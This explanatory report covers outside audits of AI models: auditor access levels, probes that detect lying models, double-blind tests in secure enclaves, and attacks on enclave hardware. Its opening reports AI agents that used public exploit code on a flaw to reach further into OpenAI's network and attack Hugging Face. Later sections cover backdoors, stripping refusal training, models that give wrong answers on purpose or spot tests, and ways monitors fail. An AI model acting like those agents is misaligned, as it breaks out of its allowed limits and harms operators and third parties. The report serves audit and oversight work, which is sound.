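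The Hugging Face investigation describes one case in which a published flaw was exploited, though the flaw came from ordinary software security, not an AI audit. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents noticed that a machine beneath their test environment had a recently disclosed flaw in its operating system, Linux. They found public attack code for the flaw, adapted it, and used it to get further into OpenAI's network.

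The agents could use that disclosure because the code was available and the machine was still vulnerable. A report that said only "some Linux machines have a serious flaw" would have helped them much less, and the code would not have worked on a fully repaired machine. The risk from publishing depends on how much detail the report gives and whether the people affected have had time to fix the flaw. Neither factor would have made a difference to Irregular's open connection or the contractor's account.

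## How much access does an auditor need?

Badly isolated tests caused most of the 2026 breaches, but developers also have to decide how much of a model an outside auditor may see. That depends on what the audit is meant to find out. An auditor can learn almost entirely from a lending program's decisions whether it approves men more often than women. To learn whether a chatbot deceives its users, the auditor may also need to see some of the calculations behind its answers.

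### What black-box tests miss

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. One of their main reasons is that a chatbot accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. Tests can therefore prove that a failure exists, but can't rule out failures on untested inputs. For example, black-box tests are unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. An auditor who never types the trigger will see a normal model.

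With black-box access, an auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal may come from the model itself or from a filter in front of it. The difference matters because a stolen copy of the model would lack the filter. Asking the chatbot why it refused won't settle the question, since language models' explanations often don't match how they produced their answers.

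White-box access lets the auditor fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still contain the harmful knowledge, and researchers have almost entirely undone refusal training with a small number of examples. An auditor who does the same can find out what someone who stole the model could get from it. The auditor can also use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, or change the model's activations directly. Changing the activations may expose failures, such as backdoors, whose triggers would be very hard to guess.

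Casper and colleagues also want auditors to study what a model's activations represent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. If no program could work out the user's politics from the activations, that would be better evidence that the chatbot doesn't do this than sample conversations could give. But a capable model will probably infer the user's politics from their messages. The auditor would then learn only that the model could flatter the user, which they already suspected.

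Some problems are easier to find in the training data than in the model, and looking there doesn't require the model's weights. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor also doesn't need the weights to learn which tests the company has already run, and can then spend the time on different ones.

### Deep access without a copy of the weights

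The usual objection to deeper access is that something will leak. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can use white-box methods while the weights stay on the developer's machines, an arrangement they call "de facto white-box access". The auditor writes an analysis, perhaps testing it first on a mock model, and the developer's system runs it on the real one. For work that needs unrestricted access, auditors could go to a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 nuclear inspectors already work on site. Contracts and professional rules, like those that bind financial auditors, would add a penalty for leaking.

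They believe that with these measures, auditors would pose about the same risk of leaks as a developer's own employees. Employees may even be more likely to carry know-how to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. The comparison is reasonable, but auditors add to the number of people with access.

The technical part of the answer is less settled than the rest. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the model's weights, and that nobody has yet designed an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure enough. They suggest that developers should be able to object to a particular request and have someone else decide.

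### Access to the model, to information and to time

Charnock and colleagues describe three aspects of access: what the auditor can do with the model, what the company tells the auditor about it, and how long the auditor has. The information covers training data, how the company deploys the model, the company's own test results and its safeguards. They combine the three aspects into three access levels, which they match to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term exactly.

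| Access level | What the auditor gets | What this can reveal | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including ones without refusal training; the model's written reasoning; basic facts about training and safeguards | Obvious dangerous abilities and weaknesses | Ways past the safeguards |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities, filter responses and details of the company's test methods | Hidden abilities, and more precise estimates of known ones | Design details, and datasets that bring out harmful behaviour |
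| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, the filters themselves, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Failures that tests of inputs and outputs miss entirely | Parts of the weights, exact filter settings and training methods |

AL1 might be appropriate for a minor update, AL2 for a model much more capable than the last, and AL3 for a case where the decision to release depends on the audit. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. In January 2026, they knew of no outside auditor that had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

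Besides temporary accounts, access records and interfaces, they suggest safeguards for particular kinds of access. Auditors can work with model internals on the company's premises and view the details of filters in a monitored environment. The company can also share its reports on biological risks only with auditors who have strong security.

The levels rank access by how much it reveals about the model's workings, not by how much harm it could do. Even at AL1, the auditor can use a model without refusal training and switch off its filters, so the developer has already accepted one of the largest risks to the public. Much of the extra risk at higher levels is to trade secrets, although the filters' exact settings are also security secrets.

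Giving auditors more time doesn't reveal any of the developer's secrets, but they often get little of it. Under the EU code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, while outside auditors of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025. In one to three weeks, auditors can usually run existing tests but not design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. A longer audit may delay a release, and the developer may change the model during the audit.

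Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can fully replace another. A backdoor may be very hard to find with queries alone, even for an auditor who has the whole training dataset. But deeper access can partly make up for a short audit. For instance, an auditor who can see token probabilities needs fewer queries to reach a precise estimate.

### How sure an audit can be

Brundage and colleagues start with how much confidence the audit should give, then work out what access that requires. The costs below are their rough estimates.

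| Assurance level | Typical length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, token scores and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, extensive documents and staff interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
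| 3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even about fairly small training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

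Much of the extra access at the higher levels is to the company rather than to a single model, because a thorough audit of one model can give a false impression of the whole business. A developer may also have research models, versions customised for particular clients, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor given only the full weights of the public chatbot would learn nothing about these.

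Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to be practical by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if companies and governments invested heavily.

They also suggest that if a company refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. This seems a sensible rule for trade secrets, because it lets the company keep the secret but denies it a clean report on the part the auditor couldn't check.

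### Auditors on the premises

Embedded evaluators can, in principle, examine internals and documents without removing either from the company. METR's "employee-like access" at Anthropic is an example. But an auditor can work in the company's offices and still see very little. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, answered seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. The researchers saw enough records to correct OpenAI's first account of the agents' goals, but they couldn't test whether the model would behave the same way again.

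Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators who see a great deal with a larger group of outside auditors who see less but are more independent. Embedded evaluators can follow decisions as the company makes them, while outsiders can repeat one another's tests without asking the company for permission. There is a separate dispute over what embedded evaluators may publish.

### What the developers want

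Developers generally prefer to settle the depth of an audit case by case. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes outside assessment as a complement to internal testing, not a replacement for it. A narrow check may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. The depth should depend on the model, its use, the risk and the assessor's qualifications.

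The Frontier Model Forum gives practical reasons for limiting access. Few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and repeating a company's evaluations in full takes a lot of time and computing power. It may also be infeasible if the methods depend on sensitive intellectual property or on systems that the company can't share securely. These are fair points, although the intellectual property concern is mainly about trade secrets. The larger problem is that the developer decides how to apply the criteria and has the most to lose from an unfavourable result.

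Google went further in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Source code is different from activations or weights, but researchers can measure how much an auditor loses by seeing only outputs.

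### An experiment with access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues did this in November 2026 for three audit tasks. For each task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it could use, and how many adjustable numbers (parameters) it had, which was their measure of computing power.

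A probe h takes everything the auditor can see, S, and produces an estimate h(S) of what the auditor wants to know. The researchers trained probes at every combination of access a, data n and computing power p, with 64 runs for each, and recorded the best performance, P(a, n, p). They drew contour lines through combinations that performed equally well. Where a line connects low access and plenty of data to high access and little data, an auditor can substitute data for access, or access for data. P is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, because a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

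The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and gave each probe between 4 and 100 queries. They measured the average error of each probe's estimates, on a scale where 0.01 is one percentage point.

- With a probe of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10.
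- A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries.
- More access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The model's outputs define the gap, so the internals add little information. The benefit of computing power is less relevant to real audits, because the probe had to learn from examples how to compare two averages, whereas a human auditor can subtract one from the other.

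The second task was to catch a dishonest developer. The auditor sends a query, but the developer returns the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision while looking plausible. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers for this and scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

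A probe that saw only the model's yes-or-no decision scored about 0.50. More queries or a larger probe did not help, because the decision alone gives no sign of which input produced it. Adding the model's raw score raised the average by 0.08. Adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, bringing it to about 0.69. That average includes probes trained on very little data. For probes that saw more than the decision, more queries helped up to about 100 per model.

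How much access the auditor needed also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In one variation, the researchers swapped in the nearest input that received the opposite decision, without matching the model's confidence. These inputs tended to be borderline cases with raw scores close to zero, so an auditor could detect the swaps almost perfectly from the raw score alone.

### Detecting lies in language models

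For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model normally judged that statement correctly. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions, and trained it on 100 to 3,000 labelled conversations.

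Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of conversations from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 for probes without hidden-layer access and 0.06 for probes with it. With 3,000 conversations, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The amount of extra data needed to make up for less access varied widely between models. The table gives average AUROC for the largest probes. Probes without access to a hidden layer still received the reply and a summary of its token probabilities.

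| Model | 3,000 conversations, no hidden layer | 100 conversations, one hidden layer | 3,000 conversations, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

Using 30 times as much data more than made up for the missing layer for Mistral, just made up for it for Gemma, and fell far short for Qwen. A rule that set the same level of access for every model could therefore require too much for one and too little for another.

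These high scores applied only to the kind of lie the probes were trained on. The researchers also tested them on models that denied knowing the answer to a weapons question, picked a wrong option on purpose, or misdescribed their own character. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When Llama picked wrong options on purpose, probes with full access scored 0.49, lower than the 0.57 for probes with only the text and token probabilities. The deeper probes may have learned to detect the effect of an instruction to lie, which was missing in those cases.

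This is a reason not to assume that more access always gives a better audit. But the experiment left out fine-tuning and gradient searches, two of the main reasons for wanting white-box access, so it isn't a general case against such access. It also measured computing power only by the size of the probe, and didn't test how much it would help an auditor to use more computing power to run many more attacks on the model.

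### Two audits and the least access they need

Suppose an auditor has to find out whether a bank's lending program approves men and women at different rates. The auditor sends realistic applications from 2,000 men and 2,000 women, and the program approves 62 percent of the men and 55 percent of the women. The gap is 7 percentage points. For n applicants in each group and approval rates p₁ and p₂, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

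1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

which here is about 3 points. With 100 applicants in each group it would be about 14 points, and the result would be useless. The weights wouldn't reduce the margin at all, but more applications would. So the least access that answers the question is black-box access with a generous query limit, plus enough information about real applicants to make the test applications realistic.

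An audit that relies only on a program's decisions assumes that the bank returns the real ones. The decisions alone don't show whether the bank has substituted others, so the auditor should also send some of the same applications through the channel that ordinary customers use. If the answers differ, the auditor has a reason to ask for more access and would need it to explain the difference, probably starting with the training data.

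To test whether a chatbot tells users things it has learned are false, an auditor can begin with black-box access, asking a factual question several times in a neutral way and again when the user clearly wants a particular answer. If the chatbot is right every time in the neutral setting and wrong under pressure, that is good evidence of deception. But this method works only if the auditor knows the truth and thinks of the right kind of pressure. It also fails if the chatbot recognises the test and behaves well.

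The next step would be to get activations from one layer near the output, along with a few hundred labelled examples of lies and honest answers. The developer can keep the weights, and evidence from the four models suggests that asking for activations from every layer would add little.

Sharing even one layer's activations carries some risk, because raw activations near the output would help someone extract the model's last layer. The developer could share a summary of them instead. Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over each reply and compressed them from at least 5,120 numbers to 256, and the probes still worked well. They did this to keep the probes small and didn't test whether it prevents copying, but their result suggests that an auditor can work with much less than the raw activations.

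The auditor should also test the detector on several kinds of lie before relying on it, and check by hand what it flags. Suppose it catches 95 percent of lies and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, 100,000 replies will contain 100 lies. The detector will catch 95 of them but also flag 4,995 honest replies, so only about one flag in 54 will be correct.

An auditor can measure a program's approval rates from its outputs alone, as precisely as the number of queries allows. Checking whether a chatbot lies can require more access, because a false statement looks the same whether the chatbot was mistaken or lying. To tell the difference, the auditor needs evidence of what the model had learned, and that evidence sometimes has to come from inside the model.

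## Can a model be tested without exposing its weights or the test questions?

When an auditor sends a question to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can read it. The question may then end up in the next model's training data, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate that model's score. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare this to a student peeking at the exam paper. The auditor could avoid the problem by running the model on its own machines, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights.

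Leaks of test questions seem to be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of them in about half of 31 models. Developers can promise not to log an auditor's questions, but the auditor can't easily check whether they did, and a careless engineer could break the promise without knowing. An auditor could keep its questions secret by running the model itself, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside auditor that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights for this purpose.

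In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced that they had tested a commercial model inside a secure enclave without exposing the weights or the questions.

### What a secure enclave does

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also certifies the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, so anyone who inspects that memory should find only scrambled data.

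Even with encryption, the program running inside the enclave could be copying everything to the machine's owner, so the user needs to know which program it is. The chip therefore computes a hash of each piece of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. The chip signs these hashes to produce a statement called an attestation. The user compares the hashes in it with those of the software they expect, and sends their data only if all of them match. The user also includes a new random number in each request for an attestation, so that nobody can answer with an old one.

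A fingerprint is only useful if the user knows which software it belongs to. Ideally the software is public, and anyone who builds it from the source code gets an identical file with the same hash. If someone substituted different software, one honest person could expose the switch by building the public version and comparing the hashes.

Cloud companies offer enclaves to customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data. In an audit, the developer and the auditor use the same machine and want to hide data from each other. Trask and colleagues use an old puzzle to explain how this can work. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their balances. The millionaires agree on a short program that takes both balances, prints the name of the richer person and deletes everything. Each checks the attestation to make sure the enclave is running that program,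 and then enters a balance. In an audit, the developer would enter the weights and the auditor would enter the test questions.

### The Gemini pilot, step by step

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google has described as the fastest and cheapest in its 2.5 family. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, supplied PySyft, the program that coordinated the two sides. AVERI was the auditor in the first test. It is a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, who was also lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI used questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. No model had processed these questions before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

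Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the auditor prepares the questions and any code of its own.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The only special power this gives them is that they can switch it off.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model and the questions to practise on.
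5. Each side uploads its code and its secrets. Either can black out parts of its code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither auditor could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's responses. AVERI decrypted the responses from its own test, and its staff marked them. MINT Research reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures.

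Nobody published a safety score from the pilot, so the public learned something about the method but not whether Gemini is safe. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free credits for using models from Google DeepMind and other developers.

The test ran on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor attached to a Google cloud machine with Intel's enclave technology. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5 percent, based on measurements Nvidia published in 2023. They don't give a figure for the pilot itself.

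### How to approve code without reading it

In the millionaires' problem, both parties can read the whole program. In an audit, the developer may not want the auditor to read all the code that runs its model, and the auditor may want to hide how it marks the answers. But the auditor still has to be sure that the developer's hidden code won't send the test questions to the developer.

Trask and colleagues' solution relies on even secret code being made of ordinary operations. Running a language model mostly means multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, using operations that public software libraries provide. The developer's secret is which operations it uses and in what order. The developer can black out a passage of code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that the passage uses only operations from an agreed list. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so a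 passage of 300 hidden lines would fail the check if one line tried to contact an outside server. The auditor learns that the hidden lines can't pass on the test questions, but not what the lines do.

Hiding the auditor's code is harder, because the auditor may receive the result, and the code could copy some of the weights into it even without a network connection. The auditor's list therefore also has to exclude operations that would reveal the developer's secrets. The developer might want to limit the size of the result too.

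### What AVERI had to take on trust

The pilot didn't fully follow this design. Gemini uses some of Google's own operations, which aren't in any public library, and the team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering work. As a result, AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or have it checked against the list. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it.

AVERI also had to trust Google's part in the attestation, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, and outsiders have validated the process Google uses to build it. But nobody else can build an identical copy, because each build requires Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation report.

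The usual argument for enclaves assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker have little reason to collude against the user. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer from whom the auditor was trying to keep its questions. The set-up made it much less likely that a question would end up in Google's training data through a forgotten log file, which is probably the most common danger. The pilot is weaker evidence that the questions would have been safe if Google had been determined to read them.

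An earlier demonstration had a more neutral host but used no confidential model or questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes a test by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AISI in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft and Nvidia verified the attestation. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's confidential questions. The outside researcher could also see the model's entire architecture.

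Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. By 2026 the developer and the auditors were using real secrets, but Trask and colleagues still found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing.

### Looking inside a model in an enclave

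Both demonstrations collected only a model's answers, but some audits also need activations or gradients. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a system for recording activations, changing them and calculating gradients inside an enclave, with controls on what data can leave.

McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe a trial of this approach on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight graphics processors. The enclave added 33 to 38 percent to the running time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for ordinary use. The trial used enclave software from their company, Tinfoil, so they have an interest in its success. However, they report the higher figure and explain it.

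A graphics processor normally saves time by replaying recorded instructions for each token. The replay skips the code that copies out activations, so the auditor has to turn the replay off. The main processor then sends hundreds of instructions for every token, and in an enclave each one crosses an encrypted link.

Turning off the replay slows a job even without an enclave. In one set of measurements, a job took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool that records activations, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave. The audit took nearly five times as long as ordinary use, but most of the delay came from recording the activations, which the auditor would have to do anyway. That delay seems acceptable for an audit that needs a few thousand conversations, like the tests for lying described earlier.

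### Other ways to protect the weights or the questions

Several other designs protect only part of what an enclave protects, or depend on different people being honest.

| Method | Does the auditor get the weights? | Does the developer see the questions? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-blind test in an enclave | No | No | Chip makers, and whoever controls the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes | Mathematics, and a great deal of computing power |
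| Hashed answer key | No | Yes, but not the answers | Answers that are exact and hard to guess |
| AI auditor in an enclave | No | Usually, since it approves the instructions | The AI auditor's judgement, and complete records |
| Controlled search of training data | No | Yes | The developer's honesty |
| Secure room at the developer's premises | Sometimes, but only to use on site | Usually | The developer's machines and rules |

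**Audits with a public record.** None of the seven steps in the Gemini procedure proves that the weights in the enclave belong to the model customers use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove it. The enclave hashes the weights and the test, then publishes a signed record linking the hashes to the result. Customers use the model through another enclave, which checks that its weights match the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model, and a customer who received a harmful answer could show that statement to a regulator.

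Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on Amazon enclaves without graphics processors. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on comparable processors without an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Running without a graphics processor thus raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave then more than doubled it. Newer enclaves can use graphics processors.

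Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit in enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which manufacturer to trust. This would make the result more credible, but it would also put the weights and test questions at greater risk, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose them.

A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could publish a hash of its weights, run the model on the auditor's question, and attach a proof that the weights with that hash produced the answer. The auditor wouldn't have to trust a chip maker. But the developer normally has to see the question to run the model on it, so the method protects only the weights.

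It is also slower by several orders of magnitude, according to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). At a thousandfold slowdown, a test that normally takes 20 minutes would take two weeks. Another technique, fully homomorphic encryption, allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, so it could hide the questions as well. Gloria Z considers it less practical than an enclave.

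*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a test's questions with hashes of the answers instead of the answers themselves. Each expert writes questions on a dangerous subject, hashes the answers and sends the questions and hashes to the auditor. The other experts answer the same questions separately and hash their answers too. The auditor keeps the questions on which the hashes agree, and never sees the answers. Developers can then hash their model's answers and count the matches.

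Answers have to match exactly, so if the hidden answer were "caffeine", a model that gave the chemical's systematic name would be marked wrong. They also have to be hard to guess, since anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Bricman suggests slowing this down with a hash that takes one processor core about a minute to compute. Trying 10,000 possible answers would then take one core about a week, but 100 cores less than two hours. An attacker could also use a language model to try the most likely answers first, and language models have become much better at this since 2023.

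Hashing keeps the answer key from people who want a weapon, but the questions are public, so a developer can prepare for them. The method also cannot detect a model that knows an answer and deliberately gives a wrong one.

**An AI auditor in the enclave.** An auditor could also put an AI model in the enclave to read the developer's records, so that no person outside the company has to read them. For example, the model could search training records for conversations that users had asked the company to delete. The auditor and the developer would agree on what the model may read and what it may report, perhaps just one yes or no each week.

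If the AI auditor is an open model, both sides can inspect it, but the developer can also test text on its own copy until it finds some that fools the model. The developer could also leave out incriminating records. A wrong "yes" would need some kind of appeal, in which the developer puts more evidence into the enclave. So far this idea has only been prototyped.

**Controlled searches of training data.** EleutherAI, a research group, worked with OpenMined to let an outsider search a private training dataset of more than 200,000 documents. The outsider wrote a search program and tested it on made-up documents in the same format. EleutherAI reviewed the program, ran it on the real data and released only a summary of the results. To keep the trial safe, the team searched for three relatively harmless microbes.

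| Search term | Share of relevant documents found | Share of results that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| Influenza | 57% | 21% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 60% | 11% |

A search like this can show that a subject appears in the data, but it would be a poor way to measure how much information about it the data contains. The outsider also had to trust EleutherAI to run the program on the right dataset. EleutherAI acknowledges that checking this is still a problem.

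**Secure rooms.** *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) warns that remote audits expose models to theft and tampering, and treats work at the developer's premises as one of several layers of protection. The main advantage of working there is that auditors can follow unexpected leads. At OpenAI's offices, the researchers investigating the attack on Hugging Face used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board the agents had used to communicate. It would have been hard to write a program to do this before knowing what the transcripts contained.

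A secure room protects the weights better than the test questions, because the developer can record every question an auditor types into its machines. A contract can also restrict an audit as much as software can. According to MINT Research, the agreed scope of the OpenAI investigation excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training.

### Who controls the machine

Enclaves are most vulnerable to people with physical access to the hardware. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that researchers had broken the protection of Intel and AMD enclaves, weeks after the release of two other attacks. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that requires equipment costing less than $1,000 and physical access to the server. Earlier work put the cost of a similar set-up at around $170,000.

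The researchers extracted secret keys from fully updated machines. With a stolen Intel key, they could forge attestations and could also pass Nvidia's checks while running software with no enclave protection. The Gemini pilot relied on attestation from the same Intel technology and on Nvidia's protected mode.

Intel and AMD do not count physical attacks among those their enclaves are designed to prevent, and SC Media reports that neither plans to issue a fix. Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to last for the foreseeable future. They recommend checking that the machine is in a secure location, or accepting only particular processors known to be in one.

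In an audit, the enclave's location also has to protect each party from the other. The Gemini pilot ran in Google's cloud, so Google was the party best placed to attempt a physical attack. Google's weights were already on its own machines, so AVERI bore nearly all of this risk. Moving the enclave to the auditor's premises would shift the risk to the developer, which would have much more to lose. A third company's data centre, as in the 2024 demonstration, seems fairer, although the developer may object to sending its weights to a competitor's cloud.

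Software flaws can also undermine an enclave, without anyone touching the machine. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of the enclaves that WhatsApp uses to run AI on private data. The security firm found 28 issues, including eight severe ones that could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees. Gloria Z thinks the most likely problem in such systems is that the attestation omits something that affects how the software behaves. A correct signature would then give users false confidence.

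Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could also help contain a model during a cybersecurity test, because the enclave would stop if the model altered its own weights or surroundings. That would be very useful after the breaches of 2026. But as Gloria Z points out, an attestation made at launch doesn't automatically cover what happens while the software is running, so the designers would have to add further checks.

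### Following an unexpected lead

Code approved in advance suits a fixed list of questions better than an investigation. Suppose an auditor notices that a chatbot gives oddly evasive answers about one chemical. If the approved code accepts any question, the auditor can ask more. But to compare the model's activations across those answers, the auditor may need new code, which the developer will have to review.

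In the 2024 demonstration, agreeing on one simple test took almost 27 minutes. At that rate, an investigation with 40 new pieces of code would need about 18 hours of meetings, and real code would probably take longer to review. The developer could instead approve a flexible tool at the start, but a more flexible tool gives the auditor more ways to get information about the weights. Casper and colleagues found that nobody had yet solved this problem for white-box access in general.

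Trask and colleagues hope that checking an enclave will eventually be as easy as looking for the padlock icon in a web browser. Better software could shorten the code review. The legal work may be harder to automate, since the two sides still have to agree on what the auditor is allowed to do with the results and who pays if something leaks.

### When the finding itself is dangerous

An enclave can protect what goes into a test, but the results may also be dangerous. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 1,000 secret questions about weapons, and 12 of the answers would be useful to an attacker. The enclave then shuts down and deletes its data, but the auditor still has those 12 questions and answers on its own computers.

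The developer can't see what the auditor asks, so it can't use its normal monitoring to catch a dishonest auditor who is collecting harmful answers. The approved code could limit the number of questions, but even a few answers could cause harm.

Once the developer's engineers have seen the 12 questions so they can fix the flaw, the auditor can no longer rely on them in later tests of that company's models. MLCommons keeps questions in reserve to replace old ones, but someone with the right expertise has to write them. If the auditor keeps the 12 questions to itself, it can reuse them next year, but the chatbot may still be giving the same answers.

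## Does publishing a weakness help attackers more than defenders?

It depends mostly on how soon attackers would have found the weakness anyway, and how quickly somebody can fix it. If the auditor publishes the 12 dangerous questions and answers, they could help an attacker, but without publicity the developer might never fix the chatbot. Computer security specialists have argued for decades over whether to publish weaknesses. Much of what they learned applies to AI audits, though AI systems can be harder to fix than ordinary software.

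### From ciphers to hidden pits

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy had a full description of how it worked. Only the key should have to stay secret. An army can change a key quickly after a leak, but it can't easily redesign the cipher and retrain everyone who uses it. Programmers later stretched his principle into the slogan "no security through obscurity", which is the opposite of the military's own slogan, "loose lips sink ships".

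Peter Swire, an American law professor, tried to explain how both could be right. Writing to the Full Disclosure mailing list, a forum for security researchers, he asked how far Kerckhoffs's assumption can be generalised. His paper *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well stop the first trespasser, but one who escapes will step around it next time and can tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack, and computer systems usually face repeated ones. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a response from Princeton's technology policy centre, similarly argues that secrecy doesn't help much when an attacker can probe the system with little effort.

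Anyone can send a chatbot thousands of requests and learn something from each refusal, so a secret filter design probably won't stay secret for long. Secrecy is more useful if the developer makes probing harder by closing accounts after a few suspicious requests. Swire also contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which an intruder can walk past many times without noticing. By that reasoning, a developer has more reason to hide how it monitors its users and AI agents than to hide what its filter blocks.

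*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. The last column of the table below adds examples from the invented chatbot audit.

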